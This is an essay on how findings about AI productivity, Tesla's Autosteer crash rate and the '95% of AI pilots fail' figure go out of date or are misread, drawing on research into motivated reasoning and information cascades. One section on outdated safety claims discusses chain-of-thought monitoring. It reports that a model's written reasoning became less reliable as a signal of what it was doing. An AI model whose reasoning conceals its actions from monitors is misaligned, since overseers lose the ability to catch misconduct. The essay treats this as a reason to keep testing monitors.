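Other people announced that METR had now shown an 18% boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post written to correct them, rightly points out that METR had found its own data too compromised to rely on. The intervals in the table are a second reason for caution. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* makes a milder overstatement. It quotes METR's warning about weak evidence, then describes the gain as "actually pretty significant now". Its writer remembered that the original study had been "all over the place", but had only just come across the February update.

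A third version presented the old finding as the new one. The subtitle of *METR Redesigns AI Productivity Study* (2026) attributes the redesign to programmers misjudging their own speed, which METR had reported the year before, but according to the text below it, the problem was selection bias.

### Later data on other questions

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measured other effects of AI on programming with more recent data, comparing 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The data run to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers produced about 30% more lines of code, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks and features did not change detectably. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* adds that the average time to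 review and merge a change rose from 7.0 to 10.5 days.

Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. IT Brew reports that agents working alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also describes a large increase in code and a much smaller increase in software.

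Neither study measured how long a given task takes, so neither can confirm or refute METR's 19% figure. More code also doesn't necessarily mean faster work, as Becker and colleagues had warned. But these studies are probably better evidence than either METR experiment about whether a company will ship more software.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as an elaborate chart that took minutes to make but hardly matters to the project.

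METR gives its own 2025 trial as a reason to doubt such answers. The doubt is fair, but the trial's estimate of the error is also old, and nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same. Becker and colleagues' participants underestimated their time with AI by 39 minutes on a task that would take 100 minutes without it. If the survey's respondents made the same error, they would finish such a task in 72 minutes rather than the 33 they believe, which is still about 1.4 times as fast as without AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they had learned from the trial, or because they were relying on it too heavily.

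### How much can change before a result reaches its readers

AI researchers often track *task length*, measured as the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks that a model completes about half the time. If task length doubles every $d$ months, the best systems of $t$ months ago had a fraction $2^{-t/d}$ of today's. A doubling time of four months is close to recent estimates. A result twelve months old then describes systems from three doublings ago, with

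$$2^{-12/4} = \frac{1}{8}$$

of today's task length. The estimate is sensitive to the doubling time, so the table includes a slower pace as well.

| Age of the data | Task length relative to today, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 67% |
| 8 months | 25% | 45% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 18 months | 4% | 17% |

A study can easily be a year old before anyone reads it, for example if the researchers spend three months collecting data and three months writing it up, and a journal then takes six months to review it. METR was much quicker, publishing in July 2025 with data whose midpoint was April. Assuming that the length of task AI systems can handle doubles every four months, the best systems of April could handle tasks about 60% as long as the best systems of July could. By July 2026, when Sina called the tools in the study "current",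 the figure was about 7%.

That doesn't mean those tools were 7% as useful. METR's trend covers only software tasks that a computer can score automatically, and METR has said that many readers wrongly took it to cover all kinds of tasks. In early 2025, METR had found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The tasks in its own trial took two hours on average, but AI still slowed people down. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for several of the projects in the trial, but left out tests or documentation that the projects required.

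Writing code is also only part of the work. Suppose a change takes ten hours, with three spent writing the code and seven spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI wrote the code instantly, the change would still take seven hours, a saving of 30%. If reviewers then needed three extra hours to check unfamiliar code, the change would take ten hours again.

Being able to complete longer tasks also doesn't make a system equally more useful to everyone. Someone whose tasks take ten minutes may notice no difference when the limit rises from two hours to sixteen, and someone whose projects take months may still have to do most of the planning herself. The eightfold increase is therefore a good reason to suspect that a year-old result has changed, but separate evidence is needed to show how much it has changed and sometimes in which direction.

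### When the outdated claim is a reassuring one

Safety claims go out of date too. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and AI companies monitor this text for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. This works only if the written reasoning reliably shows what the model is doing. That may be a well-founded assumption for the models researchers have tested, but in September 2026 OpenAI stated that this reliability had weakened for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

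The earlier tests may all have been sound, but someone who now cites them as evidence about "AI models" in general overstates the protection they show. A company that monitored Astra with the old confidence would be over-trusting it. Weakened monitoring may still catch a good deal, so it is worth keeping, but there is reason to retest it on each new model and add other checks.

The growth in the length of tasks that models can complete doesn't indicate whether their written reasoning is becoming more or less informative. Relying on an outdated finding also has different consequences here than in the programming case. A manager who believes an old finding that AI slows programmers down may miss out on a useful tool, whereas a safety team that relies on an old, reassuring finding may miss misconduct by a model.

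### When "out of date" is a fair objection

Anyone who dislikes a finding about AI can object that the study tested old models. This is nearly always true, because companies release new models faster than researchers can finish a trial. But if that alone were enough to reject a finding, no unfavourable result could ever count against AI, and sceptics could dismiss favourable results just as easily.

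A critic who objects that a finding is out of date should therefore be able to give a reason to expect change in what the study measured, or point to a newer measurement of it. She can do both for METR's finding that AI slowed programmers. Becker and colleagues identified unreliable tools as one cause of the slowdown and expected more reliable models to do better. The newer measurement is poor, but it also suggests improvement. This is enough to reject "AI slows programmers" as an established fact about today, but not to establish that AI now speeds them up. It also doesn't count against the statement that AI slowed those 16 people in early 2025.

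The same objection would not work against the firefighter experiments on belief perseverance, even though they are more than forty years old. They are about how people hold on to explanations, and a new AI model is no reason to think this has changed.

The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed falls somewhere in between. The misjudgement depends partly on people, so better models may not have corrected it. Programmers have had more practice with AI since the 2025 study, which might make them better judges, but agents that work in the background might make the time harder to judge. METR knows of no other study that has compared programmers' beliefs about their speed with measurements for the same people and tasks. Until someone repeats the comparison, the 2025 result is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, but it isn't reliable enough to calculate how wrong they are.

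Newer evidence can also be less favourable to AI. *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis* (Gupta, 2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of programmers who said they saved at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. These figures are self-reported, Atlassian has products to sell, and the respondents may have differed between the two years. But an advocate who still quotes the 68% is making the same mistake as a sceptic who quotes the 19%, and can't defend it by saying that the tools have improved since.

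An old measurement may still be the best evidence when no newer one exists. A manager whose programmers maintain a large, mature project can start from METR's trial, allow for a much wider range of outcomes than its confidence interval, and try the tools on some of her own team's tasks. If she lets her programmers choose the tasks, she will have the same problem METR had in its second experiment.

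## Interests, group loyalty and unequal scrutiny

A sceptic who still quotes METR's 19% and an advocate who still quotes Atlassian's 68% have each kept an old figure that suits them. Either may be engaged in *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. But a consultant who sells AI training may quote the 68% because it brings in clients, even though she knows it is out of date. Her motive is financial, and her own beliefs may be accurate. Someone else may have repeated whichever figure he saw last without thinking about it.

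Anyone who wants to correct these people needs to be able to tell them apart. The inattentive man will probably drop the figure once he sees a newer one. The consultant will drop it when she starts losing clients because of it. A motivated reasoner is likely to look for something wrong with the newer figure.

Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people need a justification that seems reasonable to them before they can believe what they want, and that their wishes influence which memories and rules they use to build it. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez had students test their own saliva with a paper strip that supposedly revealed an enzyme deficiency. Students who apparently had the deficiency took longer to accept that the test had finished, and more of them repeated it.

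Repeating a test is sensible, but people who check only unwelcome results end up with biased evidence. Suppose a sceptic reads ten studies that favour AI and ten that don't, and three in each group have a serious flaw. If he checks only the favourable studies and finds every flaw, he is left with seven favourable studies and ten unfavourable ones. He rejected only flawed studies, but the sound studies were evenly split, seven to seven.

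### Loyalty or lack of thought

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks that much motivated reasoning protects a person's standing in a group. One citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends if it differs from theirs. She therefore has a reason to read the evidence as her group does, and she can do this more skilfully if she is good at reasoning.

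*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, 2017) reports an experiment with 1,111 American adults on whether political loyalty affects how people interpret data. Some saw results for a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 improved and 75 got worse, and among those who didn't, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The cream's users did worse, since 75% of them improved against 84% of the others, although the number 223 stands out. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as changes in crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers interpreted the skin cream results more accurately whatever their politics, but with the handgun results, being good with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited their side. As a result, liberals and conservatives were furthest apart on the handgun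 results among the most numerate participants.

Pennycook and Rand draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019). Their 3,446 participants judged true and false political headlines and took a test of questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) People who did well on the test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headline favoured their own party. If people mainly used reflection to defend their group, those who did well should have been more willing to believe false headlines that favoured their party.

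That result is a correlation, but Bago, Rand and Pennycook reported an experiment in *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020). People first judged headlines under time pressure while holding a pattern in memory, then judged them again without either constraint. With time to think, they believed fewer of the false headlines, regardless of which party the headlines favoured.

Differences between the two tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Many false headlines look implausible as soon as a reader stops to think. In Kahan's table, the wrong answer looks right at first. A reader who likes that answer has no reason to check it, while one who dislikes it will do the division if she can. Thinking would then help in both tasks, but loyalty would influence who bothers to think. *No Association between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (Stagnaro,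 Tappin and Rand, 2023) also casts doubt on Kahan's most striking result. People may still read evidence in a partisan way, but numerate people may be no more prone to it than others.

All these experiments were about American politics, so they can't show whether enthusiasm for AI and contempt for it are also becoming signs of group membership, though they may be.

### What different starting beliefs can justify

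Two people can read the same evidence differently without any bias. In *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out that evidence that conflicts with a person's politics usually also contradicts what she already believed. Most experiments can't show whether she doubts it because it is unwelcome or because it is probably wrong given everything else she knows.

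Suppose one reader thinks a driving aid is 80% likely to make cars safer, and another thinks it is 20% likely. Then an analyst unknown to both reports that the aid doesn't make cars safer. Both readers think there is a 50% chance that the analyst is competent. They assume that competent analysts are right 90% of the time and incompetent ones 50%.

The first reader would have expected this report from a competent analyst with probability $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.26$, and from an incompetent one with probability 0.5. Her trust in the analyst should therefore fall to

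$$\frac{0.26}{0.26+0.50}\approx 0.34.$$

The same calculation gives 0.60 for the second reader. Both readers are right to change their opinion of the analyst because of the report, even though one now thinks less of him and the other more.

But both should also become less confident that the aid works. The report has probability 0.3 if the aid works and 0.7 if it doesn't, so each reader multiplies her odds by 3/7. The first goes from 80% to 63%, and the second from 20% to 10%. If the first reader stayed at 80% because the analyst "must be incompetent", she would be using her belief to dismiss the evidence against it.

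She could reasonably change her estimate less if she knew the analyst had a poor record. If that record suggested only a 10% chance that he was competent, she would end at 77%. So trusting sources unequally doesn't prove bias. Trust in the source matters less when the analyst publishes his data and method, because she can then check the work instead of guessing at his competence.

### Corrections that were supposed to backfire

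If loyalty were strong enough, correcting an error might make people believe it more, which is called the *backfire effect*. Nyhan and Reifler reported this effect in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students a mock news story about a speech by President Bush on Iraq, and some versions added that an official inquiry had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to agree that Iraq had possessed such weapons than conservatives who did not.

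The backfire effect has not held up as a general explanation of why facts fail to change minds, though it became a popular one. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people, choosing divisive subjects where backfire should have been likely, and found no correction that produced it. Nyhan himself argued in a 2021 article, *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, that corrections usually make beliefs more accurate. He thinks misperceptions last because that gain fades and prominent people keep repeating the error.

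Loyalty may affect what people conclude from a corrected fact, even when they accept the correction. In 2016 Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected claims by Donald Trump about crime and unemployment. According to their paper, *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), his supporters became more accurate about the facts but no less favourable to him. An AI sceptic who accepts that one statistic was wrong may likewise stay a sceptic, which is reasonable if his opinion rests on other evidence.

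### Tesla and the 40% drop

In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, with its Autopilot driver-assistance package engaged, drove under a tractor-trailer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect. Its investigators added that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted this finding on Twitter the same day. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes* (2017) called the data a "perfect before-and-after comparison", because the cars had the hardware before their owners got the software.

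NHTSA had published two crash rates but not the numbers behind them. A small statistics company in Maryland sued for the data and reconstructed the calculation in Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The regulator had counted crashes in which an airbag deployed and divided them by the miles driven:

$$\frac{86}{64.8\text{ million}}\approx 1.33 \text{ per million}, \qquad \frac{192}{235.9\text{ million}}\approx 0.81 \text{ per million}.$$

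The second rate is 39% below the first. The division is correct, but the first denominator omits many miles it should include.

NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla apparently supplied the last reading before installation and the next reading after it, and for many cars one or both were missing. Suppose a car crashes at 5,000 miles and gets Autosteer at 9,000, but the first reading on file is from 10,000. NHTSA's method would count the crash but none of the miles driven before Autosteer, which pushes up the pre-Autosteer crash rate.

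The table divides the cars by what Tesla's data showed about the installation. It leaves out 135 cars with odd or incomplete records, which hardly affect the totals.

| What the data showed | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Separate readings before and after, with a gap between | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
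| Only a reading after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

Eighteen of the 86 early crashes happened in cars with no early miles. Without those 18, the rate before Autosteer is 1.05 crashes per million miles, and the drop shrinks from 39% to 22%.

NHTSA left out about 59 million miles that the cars in the second row covered between their two mileage readings, 2.6 times as many as it counted for them before Autosteer was installed. For these cars and the 5,714 in the top row combined, the crash rate fell by 41% if all the missing miles came after installation, rose by 71% if they all came before, and rose by 4% if they were split evenly. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the gaps were concentrated in cars with very few recorded miles before installation, which suggests that many of the missing miles came before Autosteer.

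Only the top row has no missing miles. For the cars in that row, the crash rate *rose* 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles.

This doesn't prove that Autosteer caused crashes. The 5,714 cars are 13% of the total, and nobody has explained why their records were complete when others weren't. With only 32 and 64 crashes to compare, the rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to about 140%. Cars wrecked before they could receive Autosteer are missing from the "before" crashes, which makes the earlier period look safer than it was. In a statistical model of the same cars, those with more miles were *less* likely to have crashed, which is strange enough to cast doubt on the data. The company wrote that it could not judge whether the data could be trusted.

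Even with perfect mileage data, the comparison would have been weak. The rates covered all miles driven, whether or not Autopilot was on (Carrier Management, 2018). Some of the early miles also came before Tesla enabled automatic emergency braking, which could have lowered the later rate by itself. NHTSA could have compared these cars with Teslas of the same years that never got Autopilot, but it hadn't asked for their data. Insurers had better evidence, but it was mixed. Quality Control Systems Corp. cites a study in which cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims but no detectable difference in claims for injury or for damage to other people's property.

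### How long the 40% lasted

In March 2018, after another driver died using Autopilot, Tesla cited the 40% figure in its defence. NHTSA contradicted the company that May, calling its own comparison "cursory" and saying that it had not assessed how well Autosteer worked (Insurance Journal, 2018). The regulator had checked only whether cars with Autosteer crashed at a higher rate, which might have been a reason to investigate further. A quick check can be good enough for that purpose and still provide no evidence that Autosteer reduces crashes.

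The company that sued for the data had first requested it in February 2017. NHTSA refused, saying that releasing it would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". It handed the data over in November 2018, after a court ruled against it. The critique came out on 8 February 2019, 750 days after the original claim.

Tesla responded by restating the 40% finding. It also objected that the critics had used only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, and that those cars' miles were about 0.5% of all the miles Teslas had driven by then. But the critics had excluded the other cars because their records were incomplete. The age of the data was a fair objection, but it also applied to the 40% finding, because all the miles in NHTSA's calculation were about 3% of the 10 billion that Teslas had since driven.

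Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds* sided with the regulator, NHTSA. Its writer couldn't follow the critics' reasons for excluding cars, said he was no expert in statistics, and found that the critics' company seemed to be one man, so he trusted the agency. Trusting a government agency over an unknown analyst is defensible, as the earlier calculation shows. But NHTSA had already called its own work cursory, and the writer could have checked the table of crashes with zero miles.

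The critics weren't all neutral either. Quality Control Systems Corp. declared no outside funding and no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors, but it had criticised NHTSA before. The Drive's *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* called the claim "definitively debunked" and suggested, without evidence, that officials might have colluded with Tesla. Its writer had a critical book about Tesla coming out that year. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, gave Claims Journal a more mundane explanation. He thought an overworked agency had done a back-of-the-envelope calculation that "probably took on greater significance than anyone intended".

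Hackaday (2019) wrote in March that NHTSA had retracted the claim. In February, the agency had said only that it was reviewing the critique and would comment as appropriate.

The 40% figure seems to have largely dropped out of use after February 2019. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* relies on the company's own figures of one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.40 million without. This comparison is also flawed, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. A letter from Senator Markey's office challenges more recent claims, such as "10x safer", which also don't rest on the 40% figure. The 40% claim is therefore better described as a case of delayed correction than as a belief that persisted after being corrected. For most of those two years, hardly anyone outside Tesla and NHTSA could have shown what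 was wrong with it.

### The 95% of pilots that failed

The statistic that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail became famous in August 2025. It pleased people who thought AI was overhyped, and it carried MIT's name. Estrada (2025) helped spread it with a Fortune article on 18 August. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune three days later, linked it to that week's fall in technology shares. Kahn also blamed a remark about a bubble by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and thought that investors were looking for reasons to sell. That would be motivated reasoning if they believed the statistic because they wanted to sell. But an investor who doubted it and expected others to panic would also have sold, out of financial self-interest.

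The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025). They worked with Project NANDA, which grew out of MIT's Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They reported how many organisations had reached each stage with two kinds of tool.

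| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a particular task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% is everyone outside the bottom right-hand cell. Of every 100 organisations, 80 never piloted a task-specific tool, 15 piloted one without success, and 5 succeeded. So if all three percentages in that row refer to the same organisations, the success rate of pilots was

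$$\frac{5}{20}=25\%,$$

and 75% of them failed, not 95%. For chatbots, Challapally and colleagues did divide by the organisations that had run pilots, and gave a success rate of about 83%. (The rounded figures in the table give 80%.) Had they done the same for the task-specific tools, they could not have written of a "95% failure rate".

The error that journalists repeated began in Challapally and colleagues' own summary. They wrote that 95% of *organisations* were getting "zero return", and in the same paragraph that 5% of *pilots* were "extracting millions in value". Neither statement follows from the table. They counted a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool with a modest benefit would have failed that test despite having some return, and a tool could have passed without earning millions.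 In an appendix, they defined success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable results. They also wrote that definitions might vary between organisations and that six months might be too short to judge a complex system.

The sample was also small. Rob Wiblin, in a 2026 video for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, infers that the 5% probably represents two or three of the 52 organisations. Challapally and colleagues didn't publish the count, but wrote that these figures came from individual interviews. Three successes out of 52 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%, even if the sample had been random, which it was not. The 25% is at least as uncertain. If ten of the organisations had run a pilot and three had succeeded, the true success rate of pilots could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

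The evidence people cite for the claim that "95% of pilots fail" therefore never supported it. Most pilots may still fail. Kahn mentions a 2023 Capgemini survey in which 88% of AI pilots never reached production. Readers who knew that survey had some reason to find the new figure believable, although reaching production is not the same as raising profits.

### The critics and their own interests

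Criticism came within about a week. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich complained that he couldn't find the basis of the 95% figure. He quoted Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School, who had read the document several times, couldn't find it either, and called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report. Raynovich also offered a database of more than 130 companies that had reported gains from AI. His firm sells research on corporate AI, and he admitted that the database was biased because it looked for successes. The database shows that some projects work, which Challapally and colleagues had never denied.

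Several critics noticed that the report's diagnosis suited its sponsors. Challapally and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on tools that don't remember or learn, recommended AI agents that do, and named NANDA among the frameworks that would decide which vendors succeed. Kahn raised this incentive after three days, but said he saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. Yet in the same article he repeated the wrong sample size, writing that the researchers had interviewed 150 executives and surveyed 350 employees. Estrada had also reported 150 interviews. Virtualization Review (2025) had published the correct numbers, 52 and 153, two days before Kahn's article.

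Wiblin made the fullest case against the figure, but he overstated some of it. He said that the report wasn't publicly available when the Fortune story went viral, but Virtualization Review gave its location on the code-sharing site GitHub the day after that story appeared. He also concluded that a quarter of custom AI tools "rapidly turn a profit", although the report counted a tool as successful if an executive or user said it had affected productivity. His employer has long urged people to take rapid progress in AI seriously, so he too had a reason to favor one conclusion. That is a reason to check his division, which is correct, since 5 divided by 20 is 25%.

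The newsletter writer Azeem Azhar also judged the figure unreliable and asked MIT about it. MCTD's *Azeem Azhar* (2022) introduces him as a start-up investor with money in AI. In December 2025 MIT's media office told him that MIT investigators had been involved, but the work was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed. MIT distanced itself from the work, but much less strongly than in its statement on the withdrawn materials-discovery paper.

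### Fifteen months later

People kept repeating the claim. On 2 November 2026, Blake (2026) presented it as MIT's finding in *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time*. On 19 November, Exame told Brazilian readers in *Por que 95% dos projetos de IA generativa não saem do piloto* (2026) that 95% of generative AI projects don't get past the pilot stage. The Exame article gave the right sample sizes, so its writer had access to more than the headline. It also advertised a two-day course on AI for chief executives.

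Others adapted the figure to their own subject. NAFEMS, an engineering association, took it to mean that only 5% of AI tools developed *in-house* reach full use. Antonio Nieto-Rodriguez used it in the preface to a new edition of his book on project management. He wrote that the pilots had failed for reasons familiar to project managers, and that these reasons were why his book existed. A Taiwanese news site published the preface as *砸千億95%打水漂！MIT揭企業AI致命傷* (roughly, "Billions spent, 95% down the drain").

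The claim of a high failure rate helps anyone who sells a remedy, such as a course, a book or a new kind of AI agent. The claim therefore had backers among both people who make their living from AI and people who think AI is overrated.

### Which claim got checked, and by whom

A small company checked the Autosteer figure at its own expense, against the wishes of the regulator that held the data, and needed almost two years to do it. The figure mainly benefited one manufacturer, which later had newer statistics to quote. Anyone with the report could check the 95% claim without a lawsuit by dividing 5 by 20, and readers were publicly questioning it within about a week. But the claim was useful to many unconnected people, and none of them had a better number to replace it. Two cases can't show that this is why it lasted longer, though it fits the finding that people give up an explanation more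 easily when they have another.

They also can't show who was reasoning from motive. Tesla's interest is obvious, but its staff may have believed the 40% figure. An editor who ran the 95% headline may have liked the claim, or may have had too little time to check it. To find out, someone would have to show the same people equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion and see whether they judged it more harshly.

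Inc. Russia describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of about 300 uses of AI at 58 American firms, of which only 19% had brought no tangible benefit so far. A sceptic can object that all the firms were Anthropic's customers, that the results came mostly from interviews instead of accounts, and that the firms don't represent the economy. Anthropic's researchers concede the last two points. But NANDA also relied on interviews with an unrepresentative group of about fifty organisations, and also had something to gain from the answer. Anyone who rejects either Anthropic's 19% or NANDA's 95% for these reasons can't consistently accept the other.

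People can learn to make this comparison. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. They told some participants to be as fair as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had come out the other way. Telling people to be fair made little difference, but those who imagined the opposite result judged the studies more evenly.

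## Models of how claims and corrections spread

Asking people to imagine the opposite result can make them judge more fairly, but a group of fair-minded people can still end up repeating a false claim. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of how this happens. People in these models go wrong because they see what others decided but not why, or because a correction never reaches them, even though nobody is loyal to a side or clings to an explanation.

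### Copying decisions without seeing the evidence

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another whether to adopt something, each seeing all the earlier decisions. An *information cascade* starts when it makes sense for someone to copy the people before her regardless of her own evidence.

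Suppose managers are deciding, one after another, whether to buy an AI coding tool. Before any trials, the odds that the tool works are even. Each manager runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. She can see who bought the tool before her, but not how their trials went.

The first manager acts on the result of her trial, so everyone can work out that result from her decision. Suppose she buys. If the second manager's trial is also favourable, he buys too. If it is unfavourable, the two trials cancel out and he tosses a coin.

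If the tool works, the first manager buys it with probability 2/3. The second then buys it if his trial is favourable, or if his trial is unfavourable and the coin comes up "buy". The chance that both buy is

$$\frac23\times\left(\frac23+\frac13\times\frac12\right)=\frac23\times\frac56=\frac59.$$

For both to refuse, the first trial must be wrong. The second must then be wrong as well, or be right and lose the coin toss:

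$$\frac13\times\left(\frac13+\frac23\times\frac12\right)=\frac13\times\frac23=\frac29.$$

In the remaining 2/9 of cases, one buys and the other refuses. If the tool doesn't work, the same figures apply with buying and refusing swapped.

| First two managers | Chance if the tool works | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| Both refuse | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| One buys, one refuses | 2/9 | 2/9 |

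Suppose the third manager sees two purchases. Two purchases are 2.5 times as likely if the tool works as if it doesn't, so her odds that it works are 2.5 to 1. An unfavourable trial of her own would halve them to 1.25 to 1, which still favours buying, so she buys whatever her trial shows. The fourth manager therefore learns nothing from her purchase, faces the same odds and also buys, as does everyone after him. In the same way, if the first two managers refuse, everyone after them refuses too.

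If the first two managers make different choices, their trials must have disagreed, and the third is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has started after ten managers is $(2/9)^5$, or about 0.05%. Since nearly every line locks eventually, the share that lock on the wrong choice is

$$\frac{2/9}{5/9+2/9}=\frac27\approx 29\%.$$

If 101 managers had pooled their trial results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. In a cascade, the hundredth manager is right about 71% of the time, hardly better than the 67% she could have reached using only her own trial. She still makes the best choice she can with what she has seen, but the managers after her miss what they would have learned if she had acted on her own trial.

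Managers who copy one another can go wrong more often when the first is slightly better informed than the rest. If her trial is right 68% of the time and everyone else's is still right two times in three, the second manager should copy her even when his own trial disagrees. The whole line then depends on one trial and is wrong 32% of the time, instead of 29% when all the trials are equally reliable. The two prominent economists who praised the materials-discovery paper may have had a similar influence on people who couldn't check the data, though nobody has measured it.

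### Ten articles from one press release

A manager who understands the cascade knows that a thousand purchases in a row are no stronger evidence than the first two, which give odds of 2.5 to 1. If she mistook just ten of them for favourable trials, she would calculate odds of $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1.

News readers can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a company issues a press release claiming that its AI tool halves the time needed to write software, and ten websites write it up without checking. A reader had given the claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. She thinks the company is twice as likely to issue such a release if the claim is true. Counting the release once gives

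$$\frac14\times 2=\frac12,$$

a probability of 33%. If she counts each article as separate evidence of the same strength, she gets

$$\frac14\times 2^{10}=256,$$

a probability of 99.6%. Her mistake is to multiply by 2 for articles that would have appeared anyway. Websites that reprint whatever arrives would have published the claim whether or not it was true.

Repetition can be evidence for a claim if editors use some judgement. Suppose each of the ten editors would run a true release 90% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, and they decide independently. Each article then multiplies the odds that the release is true by $0.9/0.8=1.125$. Ten articles multiply them by about 3.2, which raises the reader's probability from 33% to 62%. But she would also need to know about any editors who rejected the release, because a single rejection would halve her odds. If a reporter tests the tool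 with a method as accurate as a manager's trial and finds that it works, that report doubles the odds, about as much as six articles by editors who only found the release believable.

Readers can sometimes tell from shared mistakes that sources are not independent, as Simkin and Roychowdhury did with misprinted citations. Two Fortune articles on the 95% claim gave the same wrong number of interviews, which suggests that their writers did not check the report separately. Copying is harder to detect when the copied figure is accurate, because independent reporters would have found the same figure.

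### Why a cascade should be easy to break

Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that cascades are fragile because they depend on so little evidence. Suppose a university publishes a test which finds that the coding tool doesn't work. The test is right only 60% of the time, less often than any manager's own trial. Even after a million purchases, the odds in favour of the tool are only 2.5 to 1, and the test result divides them by $0.6/0.4=1.5$, leaving 1.67 to 1.

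The next manager buys if her trial is favourable and refuses if it is unfavourable, since her odds then fall to 0.83 to 1. Because her decision depends on her trial, other people can learn from it, and the cascade has ended. A new one may start in the same direction, but further public tests would make a lasting mistake less likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public evidence when private signals are right three-quarters of the time. Without public evidence, the thousandth person was in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rose to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

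Real examples are harder to interpret. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village where growers began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers decided it tasted worse. This pattern fits a fragile cascade, but each grower could also have tried the corn for its yield and dropped it for its taste without copying anyone.

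In this model, a retraction should quickly end most discredited claims that survive only through copying, provided everyone sees it before deciding. A notice on a journal's website is much less public than that, since some authors copy the reference from another paper or find an unmarked copy of the retracted one.

### Corrections that never reach the believers

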